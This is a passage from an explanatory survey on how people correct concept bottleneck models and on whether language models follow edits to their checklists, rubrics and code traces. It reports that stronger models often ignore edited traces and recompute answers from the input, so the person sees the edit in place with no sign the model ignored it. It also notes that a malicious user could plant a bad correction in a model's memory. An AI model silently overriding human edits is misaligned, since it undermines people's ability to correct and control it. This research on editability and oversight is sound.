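| Animals (85 concepts) | 98% | 19 | 12 |

Realignment requires fewer corrections partly because it improves the choice of which concept to check next. Once a person confirms that a bird has a yellow body, the model's prediction about the crown becomes less uncertain, so a policy based on uncertainty selects a different concept. When Singhi and colleagues chose concepts using the original predictions instead of the updated ones, the gain was much smaller. Realignment also helped less on celebrity faces, where the model had only eight concepts and stayed below 38% accuracy even after a person had corrected them all.

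The links between concepts reflect what usually occurs together, so they can mislead in unusual cases. If a bird has a yellow body but a black crown, correcting the body color may make a correct crown prediction wrong. A mistaken edit will spread in the same way, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that their method doesn't yet account for a user's uncertainty. An interface should at least show which other concept predictions have changed. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the idea to the residual channel, so that a correction also updates information the named concepts don't cover.

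Links between concepts can also help when a person can tell that an entry is unreliable but not what it should be. Shin and colleagues found that entering 0 for a concept that is out of view, such as the colour of a hidden wing, can raise the error sharply. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the person mark the entry as unreliable. The model then estimates it from more reliable concepts, based on which concepts occur together, which imply others and which exclude each other.

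One test reversed half of the concept predictions for images of white blood cells and marked the reversed entries as unreliable. The model then named the right cell type 76.0% of the time with the links and 13.9% without them. Replacing the same share of entries with a neutral 0.5 worked better, giving 95.3% accuracy with the links and 91.8% without them. At least on this dataset, software that resets doubtful entries to 0.5 gets most of the benefit even without the links.

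### Training a model to expect corrections

After a few corrections, the final stage receives a mix of true and predicted concepts. Standard training never includes such a mix, because the final stage learns from only true concepts or only predicted ones. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduced intervention-aware concept embedding models, which are trained on such mixes.

As Singhi and colleagues explain the method, the software corrects T concepts during training, one after another, and measures the error in the output before and after:

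loss = (error before + γ^T × error after) ÷ (1 + γ^T)

Here γ is a number of at least 1 and is unrelated to the cost weight above. The error after correction counts for more when γ is larger and when the software has corrected more concepts. With γ at 1.1 and five corrections, for example, that error gets 62% of the weight. Another part of the loss trains the model to choose the most informative concept to ask about, so the model learns to select concepts and to respond to corrections at the same time.

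According to Singhi and colleagues, these models gained more from corrections than any earlier ones, and realignment improved them further. With realignment, it took 11 corrections instead of 20 to reduce the error in the concepts to a fifth of its original level, although it improved final accuracy less. Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not include intervention-aware training in their comparison, so their results do not show whether their model would beat one trained this way.

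Every simulated correction in this training is accurate, so the training makes the output depend more heavily on edited entries. This helps only if the person editing them is usually right.

### Reusing old corrections

With ordinary corrections, a radiologist may have to fix the same mistake every day. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to the model. Each entry holds the model's internal encoding of an input it got wrong, along with the correction. When a new input's encoding is close enough to a stored one, the model applies the old correction automatically. The developers set the cut-off for closeness as loosely as they can without lowering accuracy on the training data.

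The experiments compared a memory filled with simulated corrections to fine-tuning, which uses the same data to change the model's weights. In the digit tasks, the model classifies a handwritten number as odd or even, and the concept is the digit itself.

| Task | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
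| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

On the birds, the memory raised accuracy from 5.0% to 88.7% on the images where it acted. The overall gain was 4.3 points, which implies that it acted on only about one image in twenty. The test was also easy, because the altered photographs were blurred, recoloured or noisy copies of the pictures whose corrections were in the memory. A different photograph of the same species would be harder to match.

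Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tasks, but people can inspect a memory, add to it without retraining, and delete wrong entries. This matters because a bad correction in the memory affects more than one case, and Steinmann and colleagues warn that a malicious user could add one.

The memory can also help to choose which cases a person should look at, since the model is probably wrong on a new input that resembles its past mistakes. On ordinary bird photographs, this found errors about as well as the model's own confidence in its answer. When the training images contained a coloured patch that gave away the species, the memory was clearly better, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 for the model's confidence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This helps to catch some of the confident mistakes that uncertainty misses, although the memory needed some examples without the patch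 to learn from.

### From classifiers to generators

All the experiments on selection, realignment, intervention-aware training and memory described above used classifiers. The multimodal model can also search for images, but the researchers tested its corrections only on classification.

Some of the same ideas appear in text, protein and image generators, whose developers have tried various ways of setting a concept's value, mostly for steering. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues trained their image autoencoder on edited concepts, and Guide Labs did something similar for text by adding concept injections to Steerling-8B's training. Balaji and colleagues changed related concepts together by steering molecules towards a combination of concepts found in real molecules. CBM-RAG comes closest to a selection policy by listing the most influential concepts first, but the list's effect on the written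 report is untested.

Choosing concepts by expected effect takes little computation in a small classifier but would take much more in a generator. The rule that Shin and colleagues tested runs the final stage at least twice for every concept, so a report-writing model with 20 concepts would have to produce about 40 drafts, and something would then have to judge how much they differ in meaning. Ranking concepts by their influence on the diagnosis takes less computation, but it can miss a finding such as a misplaced feeding tube, which belongs in the report even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis.

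Automatic updates to related concepts are also riskier in a generator than in a classifier. A wrong update in a classifier does no harm unless it changes the final label, but a report generator can write a sentence about each updated concept. If a radiologist corrects the heart size and the software then raises the score for fluid around the lungs, the report may describe fluid that she never looked for.

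## Why a correct edit can make the output worse

People's corrections can fail to raise accuracy because people make mistakes, but even correct values from the answer key sometimes fail to raise it. In the 2020 knee experiment, for example, using the true values slightly increased the error of one jointly trained model. This can happen because a model's final stage may learn to rely on more than the concepts a person reads.

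### Extra information in the scores

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained classifiers to sort pictures of clothes, shoes and bags into ten classes using eight concepts. One concept, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so the concept list is incomplete, meaning that even correct values for all eight concepts do not always determine the class. A simple classifier given the true concepts reached 60.0% accuracy, while a standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%.

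The extra 31 points must come from leakage, meaning information in the scores beyond the concepts themselves. In an invented example, the first stage scores "tops" at 0.99 for a T-shirt and 0.90 for a pullover. A person reads both as "yes", but the final stage can tell them apart. If the person confirms that the pullover is a top, the software replaces 0.90 with its standard value for "present" and the difference disappears. The model's concepts were already 96.7% accurate, so most of the simulated corrections overwrote right answers. As the corrections accumulated, the final stage's accuracy fell to about the level that the true concepts allow.

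Kalampalikis and colleagues stopped the leakage by cutting connections so that each class depended only on the concepts relevant to it. Scores for irrelevant concepts, such as a pullover's score for "shoes", had therefore probably carried much of the extra information. The cuts also lowered accuracy to about 57%. Adding a residual channel, like the unsupervised layer in Sun and colleagues' text generator, brought it back to 92.4%, but such a channel creates a second way for a correct edit to make the output worse.

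### When the residual channel makes up for a mistake

Suppose the true output is y = c + u, where c is a concept on the list and u is a factor not on it. The final stage outputs ĉ + z, where ĉ is the predicted concept and z is a residual value. For one input, c = 1 and u = 0, so the correct output is 1, but the first stage predicts ĉ = 0.

The edit's effect depends on what information z has learned to carry. Because training rewards correct outputs, z can learn to compensate if the first stage often misses c on inputs of this kind.

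| What z carries | Before the correction | After correcting ĉ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the missed concept (z = 1) | 0 + 1 = 1, right | 1 + 1 = 2, wrong |
| Only the missing factor (z = u = 0) | 0 + 0 = 0, wrong | 1 + 0 = 1, right |

The person sees the same mistaken 0 in both cases, makes the same correct edit, and cannot tell from the concept list which case it is.

Mistakes can also cancel out in a model without a residual channel. If the output is the sum of two listed concepts, and the model predicts 0 and 1 when the truth is 1 and 0, its output of 1 is correct. Correcting only the first concept changes the output to 2, and correcting both returns it to 1. People rarely check the whole list, so they may correct one mistake and miss the other.

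Verghese and colleagues define this kind of failure in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Let S be the set of concepts that a person has corrected. R(S) is the model's average error over the data when those concepts have their true values, the others keep their predicted values, and z stays as it was. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(no corrections)

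and correcting S is harmful if this number is above zero. Harm is "partial" if S leaves some concepts uncorrected and "endpoint" if S is the whole list. Since it is an average, a correction that counts as safe can still spoil individual outputs.

### The argument over leakage

Much of the literature treats leakage as a defect, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarizes that case before replying to it. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the input unrelated to it. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that concept scores between 0 and 1 can let the final stage use information about other concepts or about the output. Almudévar and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate concepts therefore do not guarantee a real bottleneck, and that a correction may shift the model's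 internal state in a direction the person did not intend.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot be accurate without leakage. On the bird photographs, with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, a model with minimal leakage named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which added 500 unlabelled units to the same concepts, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also had a larger area under its correction curve, partly because its accuracy was already 26 points higher before any correction.

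Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the residual holds all the information about the output that the input contains and the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** what a concept reveals about the output sits in the part of the representation that an edit changes, and not elsewhere.

Large hybrid models do not respond well to corrections by default. With an incomplete list and ordinary training, their accuracy did not rise as corrections accumulated. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this with an extra training term, the endpoint loss:

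endpoint loss = average error of f(true concepts, z)

During training, the software sets every concept to its true value, leaves the residual unchanged and penalises any remaining error. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. The loss does not directly enforce localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation follows anyway, because using a true value already provided is simpler for a network than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

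In one experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 of its internal units and set them to the true concept values during part of each training step, without training the units to predict those concepts. The units learned to predict the concepts anyway, with an average score of 81 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the network's accuracy rose when the software corrected them. The final stage of the hybrid model also came to resemble that of the low-leakage model. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average. Two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the endpoint loss shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

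One exception supports the critics. Jointly trained models with a single score per concept, using 9 of the 85 concepts for a set of animal photographs, lost accuracy as corrections were added, even with the endpoint loss. These models have no separate residual channel, so a correction overwrites the scores that contain the leaked information. The defence works best for designs that store the extra information where an edit does not change it.

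### Why the two conditions do not prevent harm

Information stored where an edit does not reach can still conflict with that edit, as in the worked case. Theorem 1 in the paper by Verghese and colleagues shows that, for any level of harm and any margin of error, however small, there is a model in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds to within that margin, and correcting the concept does at least that much harm.

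The proof constructs such a model. The concept c and the missing factor u are both coin tosses, and the true output is y = c + b × u, where b > 1. The first stage gets c wrong with a small probability p. The residual z stores only whether u matches the predicted concept ĉ, with z = 0 for a match and z = 1 for a mismatch. The final stage computes u from ĉ and z.

Take b = 10 and p = 0.01, and an input with c = 1 and u = 0, so that y = 1. If the model wrongly predicts ĉ = 0, then u matches ĉ and z is 0. The final stage correctly infers that u is 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. Now a person corrects ĉ to 1. Because z is still 0, the final stage infers that u is 1 and outputs 1 + 10 = 11, which is off by 10. Unlike in the earlier worked case, the output was already slightly wrong before the correction.

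Both conditions hold because they concern only what information the representation contains. On its own, z is unrelated to c, so the concept is localised in ĉ. The true concept and z together identify u 99% of the time, so sufficiency nearly holds. But neither condition restricts how the final stage uses the residual, and in this model changing ĉ changes what z means.

The harm in the theorem can grow without limit partly because of the units used to measure it. Increasing b increases the harm, but it also widens the range of y. As a share of the variance of y, the harm in this construction stays below 4p, or 4% in the example. However, that figure is an average over all inputs, and 99 in 100 of them need no correction. When the concept is wrong, correcting it makes the output error ten times larger.

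The theorem also conflicts less with the defence of leakage than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the later paper, had already written that the conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the final stage. And the theorem proves only that models with harmful corrections exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces them.

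### Training against harmful corrections

The endpoint loss covers only the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues add a second term, the monotonic loss, for the states on the way there:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

At each training step, the software corrects a random set of concepts and then one more. It adds a penalty if the last correction increases the output error. The penalty can change the residual channel and the final stage but not the concept predictions, since training might otherwise lower the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

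They tested both losses on bird photographs. From 312 attributes, they chose 80 sets of 50 concepts, ranging from fairly complete to very incomplete. For each set, they trained one hybrid model with neither loss, one with only the endpoint loss, and one with both. They then corrected the 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, using each photograph's own labels rather than labels for its species.

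Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them all decreased the error by 0.0019, but most correction orders still passed through a harmful state.

| | Endpoint loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful intermediate state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest increase in error partway, averaged over concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
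| Species accuracy before any correction | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Error in the concept predictions | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The model with neither loss scored 77.94%, so accuracy hardly suffered. Its concept prediction error was 0.141, slightly lower than that of the other two.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because a state counts as harmful if it raises the average error by more than a hundred-millionth. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right species, so an increase of 0.0054 would lower that probability from 50% to 49.7%. Some of the harm may also come from mistakes in the labels, which would make the "corrections" wrong.

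The benefit is just as small. With the endpoint loss, a person who corrects all 50 concepts for a photograph raises a probability of 50% to at most 50.1%. A model that ignored its concepts entirely would have no intervention harm and a monotonic loss of exactly zero, so anyone who reports a reduction in harm should also report how much corrections help.

Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more, both on the birds and in a simulation with five listed concepts. In the simulation, 84% of correction orders were harmful when training used neither loss. All the models in these experiments had linear final stages, which cannot carry out the matching trick in the theorem's proof, so harm can occur without it. Simple compensation, as in the worked case, may be enough to cause harm.

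Another remedy is to update the residual z along with the related concepts, as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes. In the worked case, if the model had learned that z tends to fall by 1 when ĉ rises by 1, the correction would lower z from 1 to 0 and the output would stay right. This works only if the residual is statistically related to the concepts, but a residual that is too closely related to them adds none of the information they lack.

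### Signs that corrections may backfire

The clothing experiment suggests checking for leakage by training a classifier on the true concepts and seeing whether the real model is more accurate. If the real model has no residual channel, any extra accuracy comes from leakage. A residual channel is expected to add accuracy too, so the developer has to switch it off first. The check can't detect leakage when the concept list is complete, because the true concepts then allow 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed.

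Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* by testing part of the list at a time. They rank the concepts from least to most related to the output and train two classifiers on the first few, one with the true values and one with the model's predictions. The true values of barely relevant concepts should be nearly useless for predicting the output, so if the model's predictions do better, they must contain extra information. They repeat this with more of the list each time and average the predictions' advantage to get a leakage score from 0 to 1. Standard concept bottleneck models scored 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on computer-drawn shapes and 0.41 on celebrity faces, where "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most.

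A builder can also test a model with deliberately wrong edits, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* does. These reveal more than correct edits, which may change little simply because the predictions were already right. However, the paper tried them with one training run per model and cautions that they do not measure leakage directly. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead estimate the share of the model's predictive power that comes from the concepts. They raised this share by randomly switching off the residual channel during training, and models with a higher share gained more from corrections.

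Neither of these checks would catch the compensating model in the worked case, because its output moves by exactly as much as the edit, whether the edit is right or wrong. To find that problem, a builder has to correct real mistakes one at a time and watch whether the output error rises partway through. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports such dips in accuracy for jointly trained models with concept scores between 0 and 1, and attributes them to leakage. In the same study, one measure of leakage for these models rose from 4.7 to 13.0 after the researchers removed a random half of the bird concepts, and to 16.3 when they removed the most predictive half. Plotting each order of correction separately helps, because a dip in one order can disappear in the average.

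### Generators with residual channels

All these measurements come from classifiers. The compensation in the worked case could also arise in a generator with a residual channel and a final stage trained on predicted concepts. Suppose the concept layer of a report generator often misses small effusions. Training rewards text that matches radiologists' reports, so the residual channel may learn to add the missing finding to the text. If a radiologist then corrects the effusion score from 0 to 1, the report, which already mentioned the effusion, might describe it as large. This prediction is inferred from the mechanism, and none of these researchers tested it.

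Generators whose final stage trains on true concepts, such as FROST and the protein model from Ismail and colleagues, are less likely to develop this problem because the residual channel has few wrong concepts to compensate for during training. The greater risk is that the residual channel carries the same information as the concept and overrides the edit.

Espinosa Zarlenga links benign leakage to the steering of language models. Turning up one well-isolated feature leaves the model's other activations unchanged, and the model needs those to write fluently. Successful steering therefore suggests that a concept can be localised in a generator too. But it does not test the harm described here, which occurs when someone corrects a wrong value that the residual already compensates for.

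Harm is also harder to measure in text. A classifier gives one answer per input, but a corrected report may gain a true sentence about the heart and lose one about the lungs. A developer could still train with both losses by giving the model the true concepts and measuring how well it predicts the reference report. But the prediction error depends mostly on wording, and a missing "no" can reverse a diagnosis while changing only one word in a hundred.

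Of the checks for classifiers, the comparison with true concepts is the hardest to adapt to reports, because two reports can describe the same findings in different words. The developer would have to score only the findings that the report mentions. The tests that use wrong edits or correct one concept at a time are easier to adapt, as long as someone checks every finding in the new text, not only the edited one.

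## Testing whether a language model follows an edited checklist or rubric

A corrected report is hard to score because nobody can say exactly which words should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate structure. For example, if a grade is the number of ticks on a rubric, removing one tick must lower the grade by one, and any other result means the model did not follow the edit.

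The tested systems need no special layer. An ordinary language model fills in a checklist, query or trace as text and then writes its decision, a design known as schema-guided reasoning. As with FROST's entity chains, the model still has access to the original input, which acts as a residual channel. The outputs are grades, verdicts and short answers rather than free text.

### Four tasks with a fixed rule

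| Dataset | Cases | What the model writes first | Edit | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 1,233 | A true-or-false rubric for a student's chemistry answer | Flip items | A grade |
| AVeriTeC | 178 | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact | 1,252 | A formal query that checks a statement against a table | Change columns or operators | True or false |
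| CRUXEval | 788 | The values of a short program's variables, line by line | Change a value | The program's output |

The model first produces both the structure and the answer. If the structure is wrong, software replaces it with the dataset's correct version (an oracle correction). If the structure is right, the software inserts an error that changes the answer it implies. The software then places the edited structure at the start of the model's own reply, and the model generates only the answer.

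### Two students, one rubric

One RiceChem question asks why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth takes so much more energy than the fourth. The rubric has eight items, such as whether the student says that the fifth electron comes from an inner shell. For one good answer, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7, which matched the answer key. The software then changed "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" from true to false, leaving the question and the student's answer the same. Given the edited rubric, the model gave a grade of 6, which was the correct grade for that rubric.

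Another student gave a much vaguer answer. This time the model marked too many items true and gave a grade of 6, when the answer key allows only two items. Given the corrected rubric, it changed the grade to 2, which the paper rightly presents as a successful correction. But the model's first grade did not follow from its own rubric, which had only four items marked true, although the paper describes that rubric as supporting a 6.

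### Consistency before and after an edit

The scores separate these two kinds of failure. Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its answer, and C the rule. Let m* and y* be the structure and the answer after the edit.

- **Self-consistency** is the share of cases where C(m) = y, so the model's answer follows from its own structure.
- **Strong faithfulness** is the share where C(m) = y and also C(m*) = y*, so the answer follows both before and after the edit.

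The difference between the two scores is the share of cases where the model appeared consistent before the edit but not after it. The first student's case passes both tests. The second student's case passes only after the edit, so it counts towards neither score.

Somov and colleagues tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They report an average gap of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four datasets, but that range seems to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. The averages below include all twelve models, and the last column shows the gap divided by self-consistency.

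| Dataset | Self-consistency | Strong faithfulness | Gap (points) | Consistent cases lost after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 | 28% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 | 35% |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 | 25% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 | 51% |

The gap on TabFact is small only because so few answers matched their query before the edit. Of those that did, a quarter no longer matched after it.

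A model may fail the test without ignoring the edit. It may have tried to apply the rule and miscounted, or given a reply that the scoring software couldn't read. Llama-3.2 3B had 0% accuracy on TabFact's true-or-false questions even before any edit, which looks like a formatting problem because guessing would get about half right. The AVeriTeC instructions call for a verdict "based on the filled checklist" but don't include the rule, so a model could read the edited checklist and reasonably reach a different verdict.

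### Why a stronger model can bypass the trace

On the code traces, Qwen-3 32B fell from 0.66 to 0.24, and Qwen3-235B fell from 0.74 to 0.16, the largest drop in the study. The three largest Llama and Qwen models lost only 6 to 13 points on the rubrics.

The difference probably depends on how easily the model can work out the answer from the input alone. One of the paper's examples is a function that adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records y = 4 and the output is 8. If someone changes the trace to y = 7, the output should be 14. But the code is still in the prompt, so a model that reads code well can work out 8 from it and ignore the trace. A weaker model depends more on the trace. A rubric grade is harder to work out from the input, because a student's essay doesn't show how many of the eight items a grader ticked.

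In fact-checking, models can also bypass the checklist because they hardly need it. Without one, they reached the right verdict 82% of the time on average. Model size alone doesn't determine how well a model follows the structure. Llama-3.1 70B kept 0.43 of its 0.60 score on the code traces, far more than the larger Qwen models.

It is debatable whether answering 8 is a fault. The edited trace is false, the instructions did not mention that anyone might edit it, and the program does return 8. Ignoring an incorrect edit keeps the output correct but takes control away from the person, who sees the edit in place and has no sign that the model ignored it.

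### Wrong edits work better than corrections

Somov and colleagues found that, for most models, edits breaking a correct structure change the answer more reliably than edits repairing an incorrect one. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method for correction, which depends on repairs changing the answer.

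However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the edit's direction. The software breaks structures only in cases the model got right and repairs them only in cases it got wrong, which are probably harder. A model that struggles with a long query may also fail to apply the corrected structure.

A newer experiment suggests that a problem's difficulty affects how well models follow edits. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, then replaced one step with a new value and checked whether the final answer changed to match. They made the same kind of edit whether or not the model had solved the original problem. GLM-5.3 gave the right new answer in 299 of the 515 cases it had originally solved (58%) and 208 of the 485 it had not (43%). So models can follow edits less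 well on problems they got wrong even when the edit doesn't correct a mistake. This could explain some or all of the asymmetry in the rubric study, although Pan and Pan edited the problem, not the model's own work.

### Stronger instructions and preference training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that someone may have edited the structure and that it should trust the structure over the input. Somov and colleagues tried this and a more forceful version that calls the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The table shows strong faithfulness for the two models they studied most closely, and the effect of further training on it.

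| Model and dataset | Standard prompt | Edits mentioned | Forceful version | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
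| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Instructions alone helped in some cases and hurt in others. The paper's conclusion that they do little is fair on average but understates their benefit for some of the larger models. On AVeriTeC, the forceful version raised Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen3-235B improved from 0.70 to 0.86 on the rubrics, but on AVeriTeC it fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and its accuracy fell to zero, which again suggests unreadable replies. A prompt that works on one task may not work on another, but trying one takes very little effort.

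The preference training uses pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer one that follows the edited structure over a "stubborn" one that keeps the old answer. The best result was on the rubrics, where Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.73. But its self-consistency also rose, from 0.63 to 0.86, so the gap between the two scores grew from 11 points to 13. The training seems to have taught the model to add up rubrics more reliably, whether or not anyone had edited them. Users still benefit, because the grade after an edit is correct more often.

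The fact-checking result is more worrying. Training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its self-consistency (whether its verdicts matched its checklists) from 0.72 to 0.93, but strong faithfulness fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Someone who looked only at the first two measures would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much easier to correct.

### Passing the structure to a tool

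The most effective remedy is to have an external program apply the rule instead of the model. In another study with eight of the models, the model copies its structure into a call to such a program, which computes the answer. After an edit, the model passes the test if it copies the edited version.

This reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. On AVeriTeC, the gap for Qwen-3 8B fell from 63 points to 3 or less. The starting gaps in this study differ from those in the main results, where the same model's gap on AVeriTeC is 41 points, so the two sets of figures should not be combined. The larger gaps that remained were mostly in small models that had trouble writing the call. On the rubrics, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 18.

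Somov and colleagues conclude from this that the difficulty of applying the rule generally explains much of the original gap, but that for code, capable models had been bypassing the trace. The tool study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tool does the calculation for the model and also removes its chance to answer from the input, and either change could close the gap.

If a rule determines the output from the checklist, software can apply that rule directly to the edited checklist instead of relying on the model to follow it. The typed decision models described by Skirzyński and colleagues work this way, and some checklist-based judges do something similar. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude models answer yes or no to each check on a piece of text, and the answers determine the verdict: the text passes only if every answer is yes.

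However, the tool lowered average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, and barely changed it on RiceChem. Failed tool calls explain part of this. Another likely reason is that a model answering without the tool can reach the right verdict despite a mistaken checklist, whereas the tool follows the checklist even where it is wrong. The tool therefore suits systems where someone will check the list. If no one does, the model may give better answers by bypassing the checklist.

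### Open-ended text has no such rule

Software can grade a chemistry answer by counting the ticks on a rubric, but counting can't produce the student's written feedback. If a teacher removes a tick, the grade drops automatically, though the model's feedback may still praise the explanation that the teacher marked as wrong. The same applies to a radiology report, since many reports would fit the corrected findings and no formula picks one.

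A system can still use part of the remedy by filling in the fixed parts of a document by rule, such as a grade or a line saying whether each finding is present, and leaving only the connecting text to the model. It can also have a second program extract the findings from the finished text and compare them with the edited list, then ask for a new draft if they disagree. The second program will make mistakes, so this check reduces the chance of a contradiction but, unlike the tool, doesn't rule it out.

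### Newer and closed models

All twelve models in the main study have openly available weights, and Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. The results don't show how a model that reasons at length before answering would handle an edit. It might notice the edit and apply it properly, or it might use the extra steps to recompute the answer from the input.

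Pan and Pan tested more recent systems and let them work step by step. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 gave the right new answer to 44% to 56% of the edited problems. Ordinary arithmetic mistakes account for some of the failures, since these models solved only 48% to 79% of the unedited problems. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which solved every unedited problem but only 12 of 20 and 9 of 17 edited ones, respectively. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a model that solves every original problem won't necessarily follow an edit.

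In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had seven vision-language models answer physics questions about pictures by first writing a structured description of the scene. Supplying the correct starting description raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 16 points, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.7 by 9 points and GPT-5.5 by 7. Bourigault suggests that a description in an unfamiliar format disrupts the checks these models normally make on their own work. If so, letting people change one entry in the model's own wording may do less damage than replacing the whole structure, though Bourigault did not compare the two.

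Closed models are also harder to test in the same way. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) studied edits to free-form reasoning. They point out that some providers use signatures to verify that nobody has altered a model's reasoning. When they put altered reasoning into the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written. A visible checklist is easier to send back, but a model may treat a checklist from the user differently from one in its own reply. The test should therefore use the same format as the finished product.

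### A test procedure for builders

A builder can run a version of this test on any pipeline that produces a readable intermediate structure.

1. **Write down what each edit should change.** Where a rule exists, put it in code. For free text, list the statements that should appear, disappear or stay the same when an item changes. Choose edits that matter. On a checklist where every item must pass, for example, correcting one failed item changes nothing if another has also failed.

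2. **Run the model without the structure.** If it often gets the answer from the input alone, it has an easy way to bypass an edit, and a successful correction proves little.

3. **Run the normal pipeline and measure self-consistency.** Keep the cases the model got wrong. Pan and Pan show that dropping them would have raised GLM-5.3's score for following edits from 50.7% to 58.1%, and these are the cases that users will most want to correct.

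4. **Make three kinds of edit.** Correct real mistakes, put in deliberate errors, and make harmless changes of wording that should leave the answer alone. The deliberate errors matter because a correction usually agrees with the input. A model that ignores the checklist and rereads the input can pass a correction test, but it will fail when the checklist says something false. Put deliberate errors into some structures that were already wrong as well, so that harder cases don't look like an effect of the edit's direction.

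5. **Delete whatever the model wrote after the edited item, then generate it again.** Old conclusions can otherwise cancel the edit. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an edit to an agent's notes changed a file's status to "unlocked", but a later line still said not to touch it, and the agent left the file where it was. Stated answers are especially risky. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that corrupting the last third of a worked solution cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with an answer line, and by 4 points when it did not. The model had mostly been copying the answer. This tendency had nearly vanished in a 32-billion-parameter model, but removing the line is easy.

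6. **Sort the results by what the model did.** It may give the answer the edit implies, repeat its old answer, give some third answer, or produce something unreadable. A repeated answer suggests a bypass, and a third answer suggests a failed calculation. Count open objections separately, because a model that points out a conflict between the checklist and the input gives the user a chance to respond.

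7. **Report corrections and deliberate errors separately, for each type of item.** An average can hide a system that follows nearly every wrong edit but few of the corrections. For free text, check the unedited items too.

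## Letting people edit a model's written reasoning and plans

Many language models reason in free-form prose before they answer, and agents that use software tools often write a plan before they act. People can edit this text. The software pauses the model before it answers, the person changes a step, the software deletes every later step, and the model continues from the edited text.

As with FROST's entity chains, the model still receives the original input and any steps before the edit, so any difference between the new continuation and the old one comes from the changed step or from chance.

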